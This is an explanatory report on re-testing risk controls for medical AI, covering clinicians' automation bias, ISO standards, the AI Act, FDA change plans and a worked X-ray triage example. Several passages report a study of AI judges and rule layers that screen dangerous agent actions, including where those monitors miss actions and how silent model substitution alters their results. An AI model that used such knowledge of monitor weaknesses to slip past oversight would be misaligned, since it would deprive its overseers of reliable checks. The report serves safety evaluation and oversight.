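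Showing the reviewer why the AI reached its verdict looks more promising. In Pesapane's experiment, the two error rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2% when reviewers also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. But the heatmaps came in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Telling reviewers where an opinion came from costs almost nothing and has better evidence, because Sossavi and colleagues randomized when reviewers were told. Reviewers corrected the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether it was a person or an AI, and in 13.6% when they didn't.

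Trying to change reviewers' attitudes beforehand seems to have less effect. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports a pilot study with mammograms in which four groups of radiologists received different messages about AI. Their errors did not differ significantly between groups. A general warning in the training material is therefore a poor reason to lower a risk estimate.

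For alerts, the obvious step is to remove the useless ones. In the New York study, about a quarter of reminders and almost a third of drug alerts repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Ancker and colleagues cite research in which the share of alerts that clinicians overrode fell after a system dropped irrelevant ones. That share would fall even if clinicians paid no more attention to the remaining alerts, because the dropped alerts were the ones they ignored. A better test is whether staff act on more of the important alerts that remain. Timing can also matter. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, staff typically reported dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record to do something else.

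Regular work without the AI might preserve skill, but the evidence is mixed. The Polish doctors had days without AI and their unaided detection still fell, while Okumura and colleagues' centre had AI in only half its rooms and saw no decline. The UK toolkit points out that reviewers also need enough time, expertise and authority to challenge the AI. A nurse with two minutes per patient can't provide much of a check, even with a well-designed screen.

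The last design is to seed ordinary work with cases whose correct answers are known, including some that the AI gets wrong. The mammogram experiments show that seeded errors can reveal automation bias, but none tested whether regular seeding keeps reviewers alert. The main reason to seed cases is to measure how well reviewers catch the AI's errors. The sepsis program misses only 20 patients a year, too few to tell quickly whether the nurses' detection has slipped. If the hospital gave the nurses 60 simulated patients whom the program had missed and they recognised 45, their true detection rate would probably be between 63% and 84%.

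Seeded cases take up staff time and have to be kept out of real treatment decisions. They also need to look like ordinary work, because nurses who know they are being tested may be more careful. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. That would catch a decline in the AI, but detecting a decline in the human check requires a test that includes the reviewers.

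## Re-verifying earlier controls after an addition

A hospital can use seeded cases to detect that its nurses now catch fewer of the program's misses, but only if someone thinks to run the test after the change that caused the decline. Standards for medical devices and machinery require a check for such side effects but give little guidance on how to do it on a trained model, where a change made for one purpose can alter almost anything else.

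### The rule on side effects

Clause 7.5 of ISO 14971, listed in ISO's public sample as "Risks arising from risk control measures", contains the duty. In van Vroonhoven's paraphrase, the manufacturer has to check that its controls don't introduce new risks and don't affect other risks. This is best read as requiring the manufacturer to look for every side effect and deal with the harmful ones, because a literal reading would rule out helpful side effects too, and few useful controls would pass.

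The second draft of a new edition of ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machines, requires designers who add a safety measure to check "whether additional hazards are introduced or other risks increased" (ISO, 2025). The designer adds any new hazard to the list of hazards and controls it like the others. A risk also doesn't count as adequately reduced until the measures are compatible with one another and leave the machine usable.

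Usability is on the list partly because people bypass measures that slow them down. Suppose a saw runs only while the operator holds down two buttons, one with each hand, and the factory adds a screen to stop flying chips. The screen blocks the operator's view, so the operator tapes down one button to lean around it. The screen stops the chips, but it has led the operator to disable an older and more important control.

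The new edition will probably keep this rule. The clause on adequate risk reduction has the same number and title in the draft as in the current edition, ISO (2010). IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* lists the main changes up to the third draft, published on 1 August 2026 after voters had rejected the first two, and none of them is to the clause that contains the rule. A change elsewhere slightly strengthens the rule by requiring designers to reduce the risk from any hazard that a guard adds. Unfortunately, the third draft also drops a passage that required designers to identify where safety functions are not separate from a machine's other functions, which anyone tracing side effects needs to know. IBF expected publication in late 2026, but the listing for ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) gives 25 April 2027.

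Drug makers have a similar check in the process they usually call *quality risk management*. *Guidance for Industry* lists new risks created by controlling old ones as a point to consider.

### Article 9(4) of the AI Act

The AI Act's equivalent requirement is looser. Article 9(4) requires providers, in their risk management measures, to give "due consideration" to the combined effects and possible interaction of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 marks no amendments to Article 9, so the regulation that delayed the Act's deadlines seems to have left this duty unchanged.

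Paragraph 4 covers interactions between requirements, such as those on data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. These interactions often coincide with interactions between controls. For example, a screen that explains each sepsis alert in detail may serve transparency but leave the nurse less time to examine the patient, which weakens human oversight. But two rounds of training that serve the same requirement, accuracy, could also undo each other, and on a narrow reading paragraph 4 would not cover that.

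"Due consideration" is also a weak duty, because a provider can consider an interaction and then do nothing about it. Paragraph 5 mostly makes up for this by requiring the residual risk from each hazard to be acceptable, which a provider can't show with an estimate that a later control has made wrong. A provider that follows the stricter rule in ISO 14971 or ISO 12100 should therefore have little trouble with paragraph 4, but complying with paragraph 4 isn't enough to meet the ISO rule.

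### Recording what each control depends on

A developer can't tell which controls a change might affect without a record of what each one depends on. DNV (2026), a Norwegian company that assesses the safety of industrial systems, recommends linking each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. People are unlikely to notice when an unrecorded assumption stops being true. DNV also recommends modelling the whole system, including people and equipment, because studying the AI component alone doesn't reveal unintended interactions. DNV sells this kind of work, but the advice is sound and takes little effort to follow.

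For the sepsis program, suppose the developer wants to retrain the model again to halve the number of false alerts. Part of the record might look like this:

| Existing control | What it depends on | Does the new retraining touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| First retraining, to miss fewer cases | Model version, alert threshold, mix of patients | Yes, the model changes |
| Nurses' four-hourly rounds | Staffing, training, which patients the program misses, how much nurses trust it | Yes, the missed patients and the number of alerts change |
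| Alarm for a failed laboratory feed | Data connection, time limit before the alarm sounds | No known link |
| Block on records of patients under 18 | Age field, access rules | No known link |

The entry for the rounds is the easiest to get wrong. The rounds found 15 of the 20 patients the old version missed, but the new version may miss different patients, so that figure may no longer hold. A developer who thinks only about software would mark the rounds as untouched because nobody is changing them.

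The record must also include the exact inputs. Yang tested one AI judge with and without a short human-written description of each proposed action. On one collection, adding the descriptions cut the judge's misses, including referrals, from seven to none, because the descriptions often revealed the danger. A company that added such descriptions before a re-test could mistakenly credit the improvement to its new control.

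The record should also describe how the test was run. Yang compared rounds of tests that used the same recorded model versions but differed in details such as the instructions and the number of cases per request. One judge missed 72 dangerous actions in one round and 48 in the other. Another raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions in one round and on six in the other. A developer who changes the test along with the system could mistake such differences for the effect of a new control.

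Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, calls for version control over everything that can affect a model's behaviour, including the training data, test data, algorithm, training process and finished model. Without the old versions, a developer who finds that a control has weakened may be unable to go back.

### Running the re-test

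The developer should test the new version on the same fixed set of cases as the old one and compare the results patient by patient. In the sepsis example, misses rise from 20 to 26 among 200 patients with sepsis. If each version had been tested on a different 200 patients, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three, and the developer could easily dismiss it. If both versions were instead tested on the same patients, the new one might miss the same 20 plus six more. If each changed result were equally likely to be a new miss or a new catch, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time.

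Comparing only the totals can hide changes in which patients are missed. The new version could also reach 26 by catching eight patients whom the old one missed and missing 14 whom it caught. The net loss would still be six, but the earlier evidence would not include more than half of the patients who now depend on the nurses. Adelard tells operators to expect every update to remove some errors and introduce others.

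The fixed set is for comparing versions. The final estimate of residual risk still needs fresh patients, as it does after any retraining.

Before re-testing, the developer sets a limit on lost protection, such as three extra missed patients per 200. The first retraining had cut misses by 20, so this limit allows a loss of 15% of that gain. The actual loss is 30%, a relative regression rate of 0.3, so the new version is over the limit.

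The developer should measure the loss from the result that first justified the control, not from the previous version's result. Otherwise, five updates could each add three misses and pass, while the total rose from 20 to 35. If each update were compared with the original 20, the second would fail because the total would have risen by six.

The test also has to include enough patients to detect a loss of the size the limit forbids. Even with no new misses in 200 patients, the true loss could be as high as about three per 200 at 95% confidence. A set of 200 is therefore only just large enough for this limit, and a single new miss would mean testing more patients.

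The next test covers all the controls together, in the order the hospital uses them. The order matters for training steps, as the experiments with pairs of defences found, and for people, since nurses may examine a patient differently after seeing the program's output. Suppose the hospital gives its nurses realistic simulations of the 26 missed patients while they can see the new program's screen. They recognise 15 of the original 20, as before, but only three of the six new ones. Eight patients go unnoticed, and at one serious harm for every five unnoticed patients, that makes 1.6 serious harms.

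If the harm from false alerts falls in proportion to their number, the new estimates are:

| Hazard | Serious harms per 10,000 admissions before the change | After, if nurses still found three-quarters | After, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program misses a case of sepsis | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| A false alert leads to needless antibiotics | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alerts draw nurses away from other patients | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
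| The laboratory feed fails | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| An alert appears on the wrong patient's record | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The overall limit is four serious harms per 10,000 admissions. The retraining is an improvement because it removes 0.4 harms per 10,000, but the program still exceeds its limit. A developer who reused the nurses' old detection rate would have concluded that the program met it. Both totals are so close to four that ordinary error in the estimates could put either on the other side of the limit, which is a reason to collect more evidence before release.

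Missed sepsis is still below its own limit of two, so exceeding the limit on lost protection does not by itself make the risk unacceptable. But someone must then decide openly whether fewer false alerts justify missing six more patients. The hospital should also consider the nights when the rounds lapse. Without the rounds, missed sepsis would now cause serious harm in 5.2 per 10,000 admissions, up from 4.0.

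The developer then replaces the old estimates in the risk file with the new ones. If any risk is over its limit, the developer adds another control and repeats the re-test.

### Partial or full re-testing

Re-testing everything after every change would be safest, but it is expensive when doctors or nurses have to take part. A partial re-test is reasonable when the new control can't affect the earlier ones, which means it doesn't change the model, the inputs to those controls or anything the controls share, such as computing capacity or a nurse's time.

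Yang's rule layer, which matches text patterns, and the AI judges do not use each other's verdicts. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the judges' results therefore could not change. Yang only needed to retest the rule layer, and could then use stored results to recount the cases that both the rules and the judges missed.

Even this simple addition had a side effect. In one collection of actions, the new rules caught two more dangerous actions but changed the verdict on a third from "block" to "send to a human". If no reviewer is available, the control no longer catches that third action. A developer who tested only the cases the new rules were written for would have missed this, so a partial re-test should at least rerun the changed control on all its old cases.

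Adelard concludes that any change to a trained model's data or training process will probably require complete revalidation, because nobody can feasibly predict the effects. Even the order of the training examples can make a significant difference. Adelard notes that with conventional software, engineers can often show that a fix has not introduced faults elsewhere, especially in parts they did not modify.

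Testing the controls together also saves work. Seven controls form 21 pairs and 127 combinations, but the hospital uses only one combination on a normal day. It can test that one, plus any in which a control is likely to lapse. If the result is bad, removing each control in turn takes seven more tests and will often reveal which one is responsible.

One objection to full re-testing is that it discourages improvement. A developer with a fix for a serious fault might delay it for months, or never release it, because everything would have to be verified again. Adelard partly accepts this, warning that keeping the safety evidence up to date may be feasible only for systems that rarely change. It wants operators to consider this while developing a system. This conclusion is more suitable for AI in a nuclear plant than for an office assistant.

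A reasonable compromise is to run all the automated tests after every change, since they take little effort to run once built. The developer can repeat the tests that need people only when the record shows a link or the possible harm is severe. If a fault is already hurting patients, the fix may have to go out first, with a restriction on use and a deadline for the remaining tests.

### Links that the record misses

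A dependency record for a trained model can be accurate but of little help. In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace which functions use a piece of code. In a neural network, many behaviours share the same weights, so the entry for each control would read "depends on the model's weights". That doesn't show which controls a particular update will damage.

A record of "no known link" therefore needs checking too. Suppose a system has ten controls marked as untouched, and one of them actually weakens with every update. If the developer re-tests three of the ten at random after each update, and each test is good enough to detect the loss, the chance of finding the weakened control is 30% after one update and 83% after five. This is too slow for a control that prevents deaths, which the developer should re-test after every update. For minor controls, random re-testing takes little effort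 and helps show whether the record is reliable. When a spot check finds a hidden link, the developer should correct the record and test the other controls marked as untouched.

### When to stop fixing and redesign

Neither ISO 14971 nor ISO 12100 sets a maximum number of rounds. Suppose the sepsis developer retrains a third time to recover the six patients. False alerts rise again, and the total returns to 4.3. A fourth version brings the total down to 4.1. Each fix works as intended, but the developer is only trading one harm for another.

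Besides taking time, each extra control adds to the number of earlier ones that need checking, and each extra attempt gives an inadequate version another chance of passing by luck. The developer should therefore write a stopping rule before the first fix. For example, it could stop after three rounds, or sooner if one fix pushes a risk back over the limit that an earlier fix had brought it under. It could also stop when the improvement from a round is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, because nobody can then tell whether the fixes are helping.

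The limit of three rounds is arbitrary, and a fourth might have succeeded. The rule can therefore allow a fourth round if someone outside the team approves it, with a written reason to expect a different result.

A redesign should remove whatever the conflicting controls share. The developer could leave the detection model unchanged and have a separate program decide which alerts to hold back until a nurse has seen the patient. That program would sometimes delay a true alert, so the complete set of controls would still need testing. But the evidence for the detection model would remain valid, and later changes to the separate program would need only a partial re-test.

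Redesigning a system whose faults are known can make years of evidence about it obsolete. Redesign makes most sense when two controls keep undoing each other's effects. If the fixes fail for unrelated reasons, such as a series of coding errors, better engineering may help more than a new design.

### Changes after release

A control can weaken even if nothing is added. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public bodies, suggests reassessing risks when a team updates the underlying model, and warns that controls can lose effectiveness over time. Van Vroonhoven explains that device manufacturers must actively collect information from use instead of waiting for complaints. They must reopen the risk file if they find a new hazard, a risk that is no longer acceptable, benefits that no longer outweigh the risk, or a change in the state of the art.

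Drift is a change, after release, in the cases a system handles. The program in the earlier example misses 8% of sepsis cases in the majority group and 16% in the minority group, for an overall rate of 10%. If the minority's share of sepsis patients rises from a quarter to a half, perhaps because a nearby hospital has closed, the overall rate rises to 12%, and the program misses four more patients a year even though the model has not changed.

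Adelard attributes drift to causes such as changes in how a plant operates and sensors that slowly degrade. It also warns that people may keep trusting a system because it used to perform well. Drift can therefore weaken the model and the human check at the same time, and counting overridden alerts may not reveal either problem. A hospital can watch for drift by tracking its mix of patients and repeating its tests with recent cases.

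A supplier can also replace the model itself. Yang sent 112 batches to one AI judge and requested claude-opus-5, but an earlier version, claude-opus-4-8, completed 50 of them. Twelve of these replacements followed a refusal by the model, and two showed some other sign of a change. The other 36 were visible only in the log.

The substitutions were also unevenly spread. The earlier version judged 32% of the dangerous actions in the collection developers had used to tune the rule layer, but 79% of those in the collection least familiar to the rule layer. Yang draws no conclusion about why. This pattern is a problem for anyone relying on such a judge, because a daily check with ordinary cases might reach the requested model while unusual cases go to another.

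The substitution did not overturn Yang's main finding, since the rule layer's misses showed no clear link to the judge's under either version. It did force a change to the analysis plan. Yang had decided beforehand to rely on whichever version answered most batches, but that would have left only 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so Yang kept them all and reported the change. Losing half the cases makes any estimate less precise. If a control stopped every action, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 0.5% with 560 actions and 1.1% with 279.

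A general model name, or alias, can point to different models at different times. When Yang requested "deepseek-chat", a model called deepseek-v4-flash answered all 1,638 calls. The remedy is to request a dated version where the supplier offers one, and to log the model that answers every call and raise an alarm when it changes. The log depends on the supplier reporting the version correctly, so regularly running a fixed set of test cases is also worthwhile.

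Such a test should count false alarms as well as misses. When Yang compared the DeepSeek judge with older results, the miss rate had barely changed, but the false-alarm rate had fallen from 8.5% to 3.3%. The wording of the test had also changed, so the new model may not fully explain the drop. A rise in false alarms could have flooded the human reviewers with referrals, and a test that counted only misses would not have detected it.

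Machinery standards are starting to deal with the same problem. According to IBF, the third draft of ISO 12100 has a new section on remote software updates and would require a machine's markings to include the version of its safety software and the values of its safety settings. An inspector could then check the marked version and settings against those in the machine's safety file. Users of a hosted AI model often can't make a similar check.

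### What regulators must assess again

Developers are responsible for re-testing their controls, but some changes must also go back to a regulator or through a formal assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Developers who expect to retrain their software could therefore need a new submission for almost every improvement. A 2022 change in the law allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which covers specified future changes in advance.

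Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan for changing an AI device describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the benefits and risks. The assessment covers each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and all the changes together. This is closer to checking how controls interact than anything in Article 9(4), although it is a written assessment and the testing comes later.

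The sepsis developer might have a plan that allows yearly retraining as long as the program misses no more than 10% of cases. The version with fewer false alerts misses 13%, so it could not be released under the plan. The developer could still apply to the FDA in the ordinary way and argue that the reduction in false alerts is worth the additional missed cases.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that a system undergo a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it happens after release, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose.

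| | FDA change control plan | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer specifies future changes | Before the FDA authorises the plan | Before the initial conformity assessment |
| A planned change that stays within its limits | No new submission | Not a substantial modification |
| An unplanned change | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose |

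Under both systems, developers benefit from deciding in advance what they will change and how they will test it, but they must still re-test a planned change. Under the AI Act, a developer may not know whether an unplanned change is substantial until it has done the tests, because a loss of accuracy in one group of patients can affect compliance without any visible sign.

The duty also moves to the hospital if the hospital makes a substantial modification, for example by setting the alert threshold far outside the range the developer assessed. The Act then treats the hospital as the provider of the modified system, so it would need evidence for controls it did not design.

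These rules are hard to apply to silent substitution. If the sepsis program relied on a hosted model, the supplier could change the program substantially by replacing that model, without any action by the developer or the hospital. The definition covers changes to a system without specifying who must make them, so the developer would probably have to treat the replacement as its own modification. It would be wise to have a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of any new version and keep the old one available until the re-test is finished.

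## A worked example: an X-ray triage system from first estimate to release

Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and wants an AI system to sort them so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. The system and its numbers are invented, but the volume is realistic. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists* describes a hospital whose radiologists reported 145,063 chest X-rays in the year to April 2024.

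Of the 100,000 X-rays, 2,000 are urgent. The AI wrongly sends 8% of these, or 160, to the routine queue. Radiologists reading that queue catch 75% of the 160 in time, which leaves 40 delayed patients a year. The hospital set its limit at 20 before testing, so it can't release the system yet. The limit is on delays because the hospital would have to wait much longer to count injuries.

The first option is to halve the AI's miss rate to 4%, which would be just enough, but a more sensitive AI also raises more false alarms. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated this kind of sorting with data from a Hamburg hospital. Cutting their AI's miss rate for collapsed lungs from 18% to 5% raised its false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. The same 15-point rise in the invented hospital would add 14,700 X-rays to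 the urgent queue, although only 2,000 of the hospital's X-rays are urgent.

Another option is a maximum wait, after which an X-ray moves to the front of the queue. In the simulation, AI sorting cut the average time to a report on a collapsed lung from 80 minutes to 36, but the longest time rose from 890 minutes to 1,178 because cases the AI missed moved down the queue. A maximum wait brought the longest time down to 979 minutes and raised the average only to 39. Suppose the invented hospital already has such a rule, and a radiologist read the X-rays of its 40 delayed patients promptly but misjudged them, so reading them sooner wouldn't help.

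### Adding a checker

The hospital therefore adds a checker, a second AI that examines the routine queue and flags X-rays that look urgent. It flags 60% of the first AI's misses, or 96, and in early trials radiologists catch 98% of those. If they still catch 75% of the other 64, the estimate is:

delayed patients = 96 × 0.02 + 64 × 0.25 = 1.9 + 16 = 17.9

The calculation now puts the system within its limit, but it relies on the 75% figure, which the hospital measured before it had a checker and on all 160 misses rather than only the 64 that the checker also misses.

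The hospital re-verifies the radiologists' check before relying on it. Only 64 such X-rays turn up each year, so it runs both programs on archived X-rays with known outcomes and picks 200 urgent ones that neither program caught. It then mixes these into the routine queue. With the checker's flags appearing on other X-rays as usual, radiologists catch 110 of the 200, or 55%. The estimate becomes:

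delayed patients = 96 × 0.02 + 64 × 0.45 = 1.9 + 28.8 = 30.7

The checker still does more good than harm, since it reduces delays from 40 to 30.7. It prevents about 22 delays among the patients it flags but adds about 13 among those it doesn't. This is a defence conflict, and the system is over its limit again.

### Finding the cause

The fall from 75% to 55% has two plausible explanations. Radiologists may look less carefully at an X-ray with no flag, or the 64 X-rays may be harder. If radiologists without a checker caught 88% of the 96 and 55% of the 64, they would still catch 75% overall. In that case the checker would not have lowered their catch rate, and the original estimate would have been wrong because it applied an average to the hardest cases.

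To tell these apart, the hospital has the same radiologists read the same 200 X-rays with the flags switched off. Half of the radiologists do this round first, and the rounds are several weeks apart so that they are less likely to remember the images. Without the flags, they catch 150, or 75%. Because the images are the same in both rounds, the difference is due to attention.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, made a similar comparison with real radiologists and simulated AI verdicts. On chest X-rays showing cancer that the supposed AI called normal, the miss rate rose from 2.7% without AI to between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on how the verdict was presented. Because the result comes from five readers and four X-rays, it is more convincing evidence that the miss rate rises than of how much it rises.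 The invented hospital's 200 X-rays are a much better test.

The test X-rays also need to be rare, because urgent cases make up only about 1 in 600 X-rays in the routine queue. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A quick test in which half the X-rays were urgent could therefore greatly overstate how many urgent cases the radiologists would catch in routine work.

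### Showing the flags later

The hospital changes the screen so that a radiologist records a verdict before seeing any flag and can revise that verdict afterward. In a new test, radiologists again catch 75% of the unflagged misses. If they still catch 98% of the flagged ones, the estimate returns to 17.9.

Kunar's experiments partly support this design. Twenty students, briefly trained to find cancers in mammograms, missed 29% of them when computer marks appeared with the image and 21% when the marks appeared after a first verdict. But the improvement came mainly from images where the mark was in the wrong place. Where a cancer had no mark, as with the 64 patients, Kunar found no clear difference. Risk compensation could also make the radiologists' first search less thorough. The full recovery to 75% is therefore optimistic, and a real hospital should expect to measure less.

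The extra step may not slow readers down. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared both arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs, and those who recorded a verdict first took no longer. But reading times varied so much between participants that the study could have missed a modest difference.

### Allowing for uncertainty

An estimate of 17.9 leaves a margin of only 2.1 patients. With the other rates fixed, the system fails if radiologists miss more than 28.25% of the unflagged cases, and the hospital has measured 25%. Whether that is good enough depends on the number of test cases, n. For a measured miss rate p, an approximate one-sided upper bound at 95% confidence is:

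upper bound = p + 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

| Test cases | Upper bound on the miss rate | Delayed patients a year | Within the limit of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30.0% | 21.1 | No |
| 800 | 27.5% | 19.5 | Yes |

Only the size of the test differs between the rows. An exact calculation gives slightly higher bounds but the same two verdicts.

The hospital should choose 800 cases from the start, because adding 600 after failing on 200 would give an inadequate system a second chance to pass. Even with 800 cases, an adequate system with a true miss rate of exactly 25% will fail about one time in three because its measured rate comes out too high.

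Finding 800 unflagged misses is also difficult. At 64 a year, this hospital would need twelve and a half years of X-rays, so it will probably have to pool archives with other hospitals. Adding the 800 cases to a year of routine work would also raise the share of urgent X-rays in the queue from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 100. If radiologists find urgent cases more easily when they are less rare, the 75% is too high, and the upper bound doesn't allow for that.

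### The cost of false flags

The checker also flags 5% of the 98,000 non-urgent X-rays, which adds 4,900 reviews a year. Radiologists see about 51 wrong flags for every correct one.

The time this takes varies widely between real systems. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024), a radiologist went through a checker's flags in batches after colleagues had finished their reports, spending about three seconds on each flag. At that speed, 4,900 looks a year would take about four hours.

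*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker closer to the invented one. It alerted radiologists in the German breast screening programme only after they had judged a suspicious examination normal. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations it flagged and 30 seconds for those the AI left unclassified. An extra 69 seconds per flag comes to 94 hours a year, although a breast examination has four images and probably takes longer to reconsider.

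The hospital could handle either, but the 5% may be too low. Topff and colleagues' checker flagged 21% of 25,104 chest X-rays, and the first reviewer considered only 47 of its 5,289 flags clinically relevant. At a 21% flag rate, the invented hospital would have nearly 20,700 extra looks, with 215 wrong flags for every right one. Alert fatigue could then lower the 98%.

### The risk register

HSE's *Risk Assessment Form* (2023), from the Irish health service, has separate spaces for existing controls, additional controls, and the risk before and after the existing ones. It also asks for an owner and a target. The hospital's register keeps the same basic structure but uses counts instead of scores from 1 to 5:

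| Hazard | Controls | Residual risk | Limit | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI sends an urgent X-ray to the routine queue | Radiologists' reading, checker with delayed flags | 17.9 delayed patients a year, upper bound 19.5 if the other rates are exact | 20 | Head of radiology | Acceptable only if a new test confirms the 98% |
| False flags take up radiologists' time | None yet | 4,900 extra looks a year, effect on patients not estimated | Not set | Radiology manager | Open |
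| The checker stops working | Alarm, not yet tested | Delays at a rate of 40 a year while it is off | Counts towards the 20 above | IT manager | Open |
| A patient has an urgent condition that neither program looks for | Radiologists' reading | Not estimated | Not set | Clinical safety officer | Open |

The third row matters because the margin is only 2.1. If the checker were off for 34 days in a year, the extra delays would use it all up.

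The last row is easy to leave out because testing how accurately the AI detects its target conditions wouldn't reveal the hazard. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) found that moving some patients forward can delay others with urgent conditions that no AI is designed to detect. The hospital could estimate this delay by simulating its own queue. Until it fills the gaps in the second and fourth rows, it can't judge the overall residual risk, even if the first row passes.

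### The assumption most likely to overturn the decision

Changing one rate at a time shows how little room each has:

| Rate | Value in the estimate | The system fails if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent X-rays that the AI misses | 8% | above 8.9% |
| AI misses that the checker flags | 60% | below 54.3% |
| Flagged misses that radiologists catch | 98% | below 95.8% |
| Unflagged misses that radiologists catch | 75% | below 71.75% |

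The AI's miss rate has the smallest margin in percentage points, but the hospital can measure it accurately. An archive large enough to contain 800 unflagged misses would also contain about 25,000 urgent X-rays, and the hospital can run both programs on them without radiologists. The 75% comes from a test of the new screen. The 98% is the weakest number in the estimate because it comes from trials in which the flags appeared alongside the image, and the hospital has since changed that arrangement.

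Reaching 98% is also harder than it sounds. If radiologists catch 75% of the 96 flagged X-rays before seeing the flag, they find 72 without help. To reach 98%, they must change their minds on 22 of the remaining 24, while dismissing thousands of wrong flags. If they dismiss four of those 24 flags, or one in six, the total is exactly 20. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct computer marks, which is also one in six. Most of the dismissed marks pointed to faint nodules, which a radiologist is likely to have overlooked the first time.

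Other studies also suggest that people are reluctant to revise a verdict. Kunar's students missed 6% of correctly marked cancers when the mark came with the image and 11% when it came afterwards. A miss rate of 11% on the hospital's flagged X-rays would bring the total to 26.6. Fogliato and colleagues' participants changed their verdict in only about 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with it, though the AI was often wrong in those cases. The German radiologists were more willing. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The hospital would also need to know how many of the rejected alerts were correct, but Eisemann and colleagues don't report this.

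The hospital should therefore test the flagged X-rays with the new screen before release. The same archive would supply about 1,200 of them. If radiologists missed 24, or 2%, combining the uncertainty in both of their catch rates would give an upper bound of about 19.7, and the first row of the register would pass.

If they missed many more, the hospital could have a second radiologist review every flag the first one dismissed, much as Kunar suggests referring disputed cases to a third party. At three seconds per flag, this would add only about four hours a year. But it would be another new control, and the first radiologist might dismiss flags more readily knowing that a colleague would check them.
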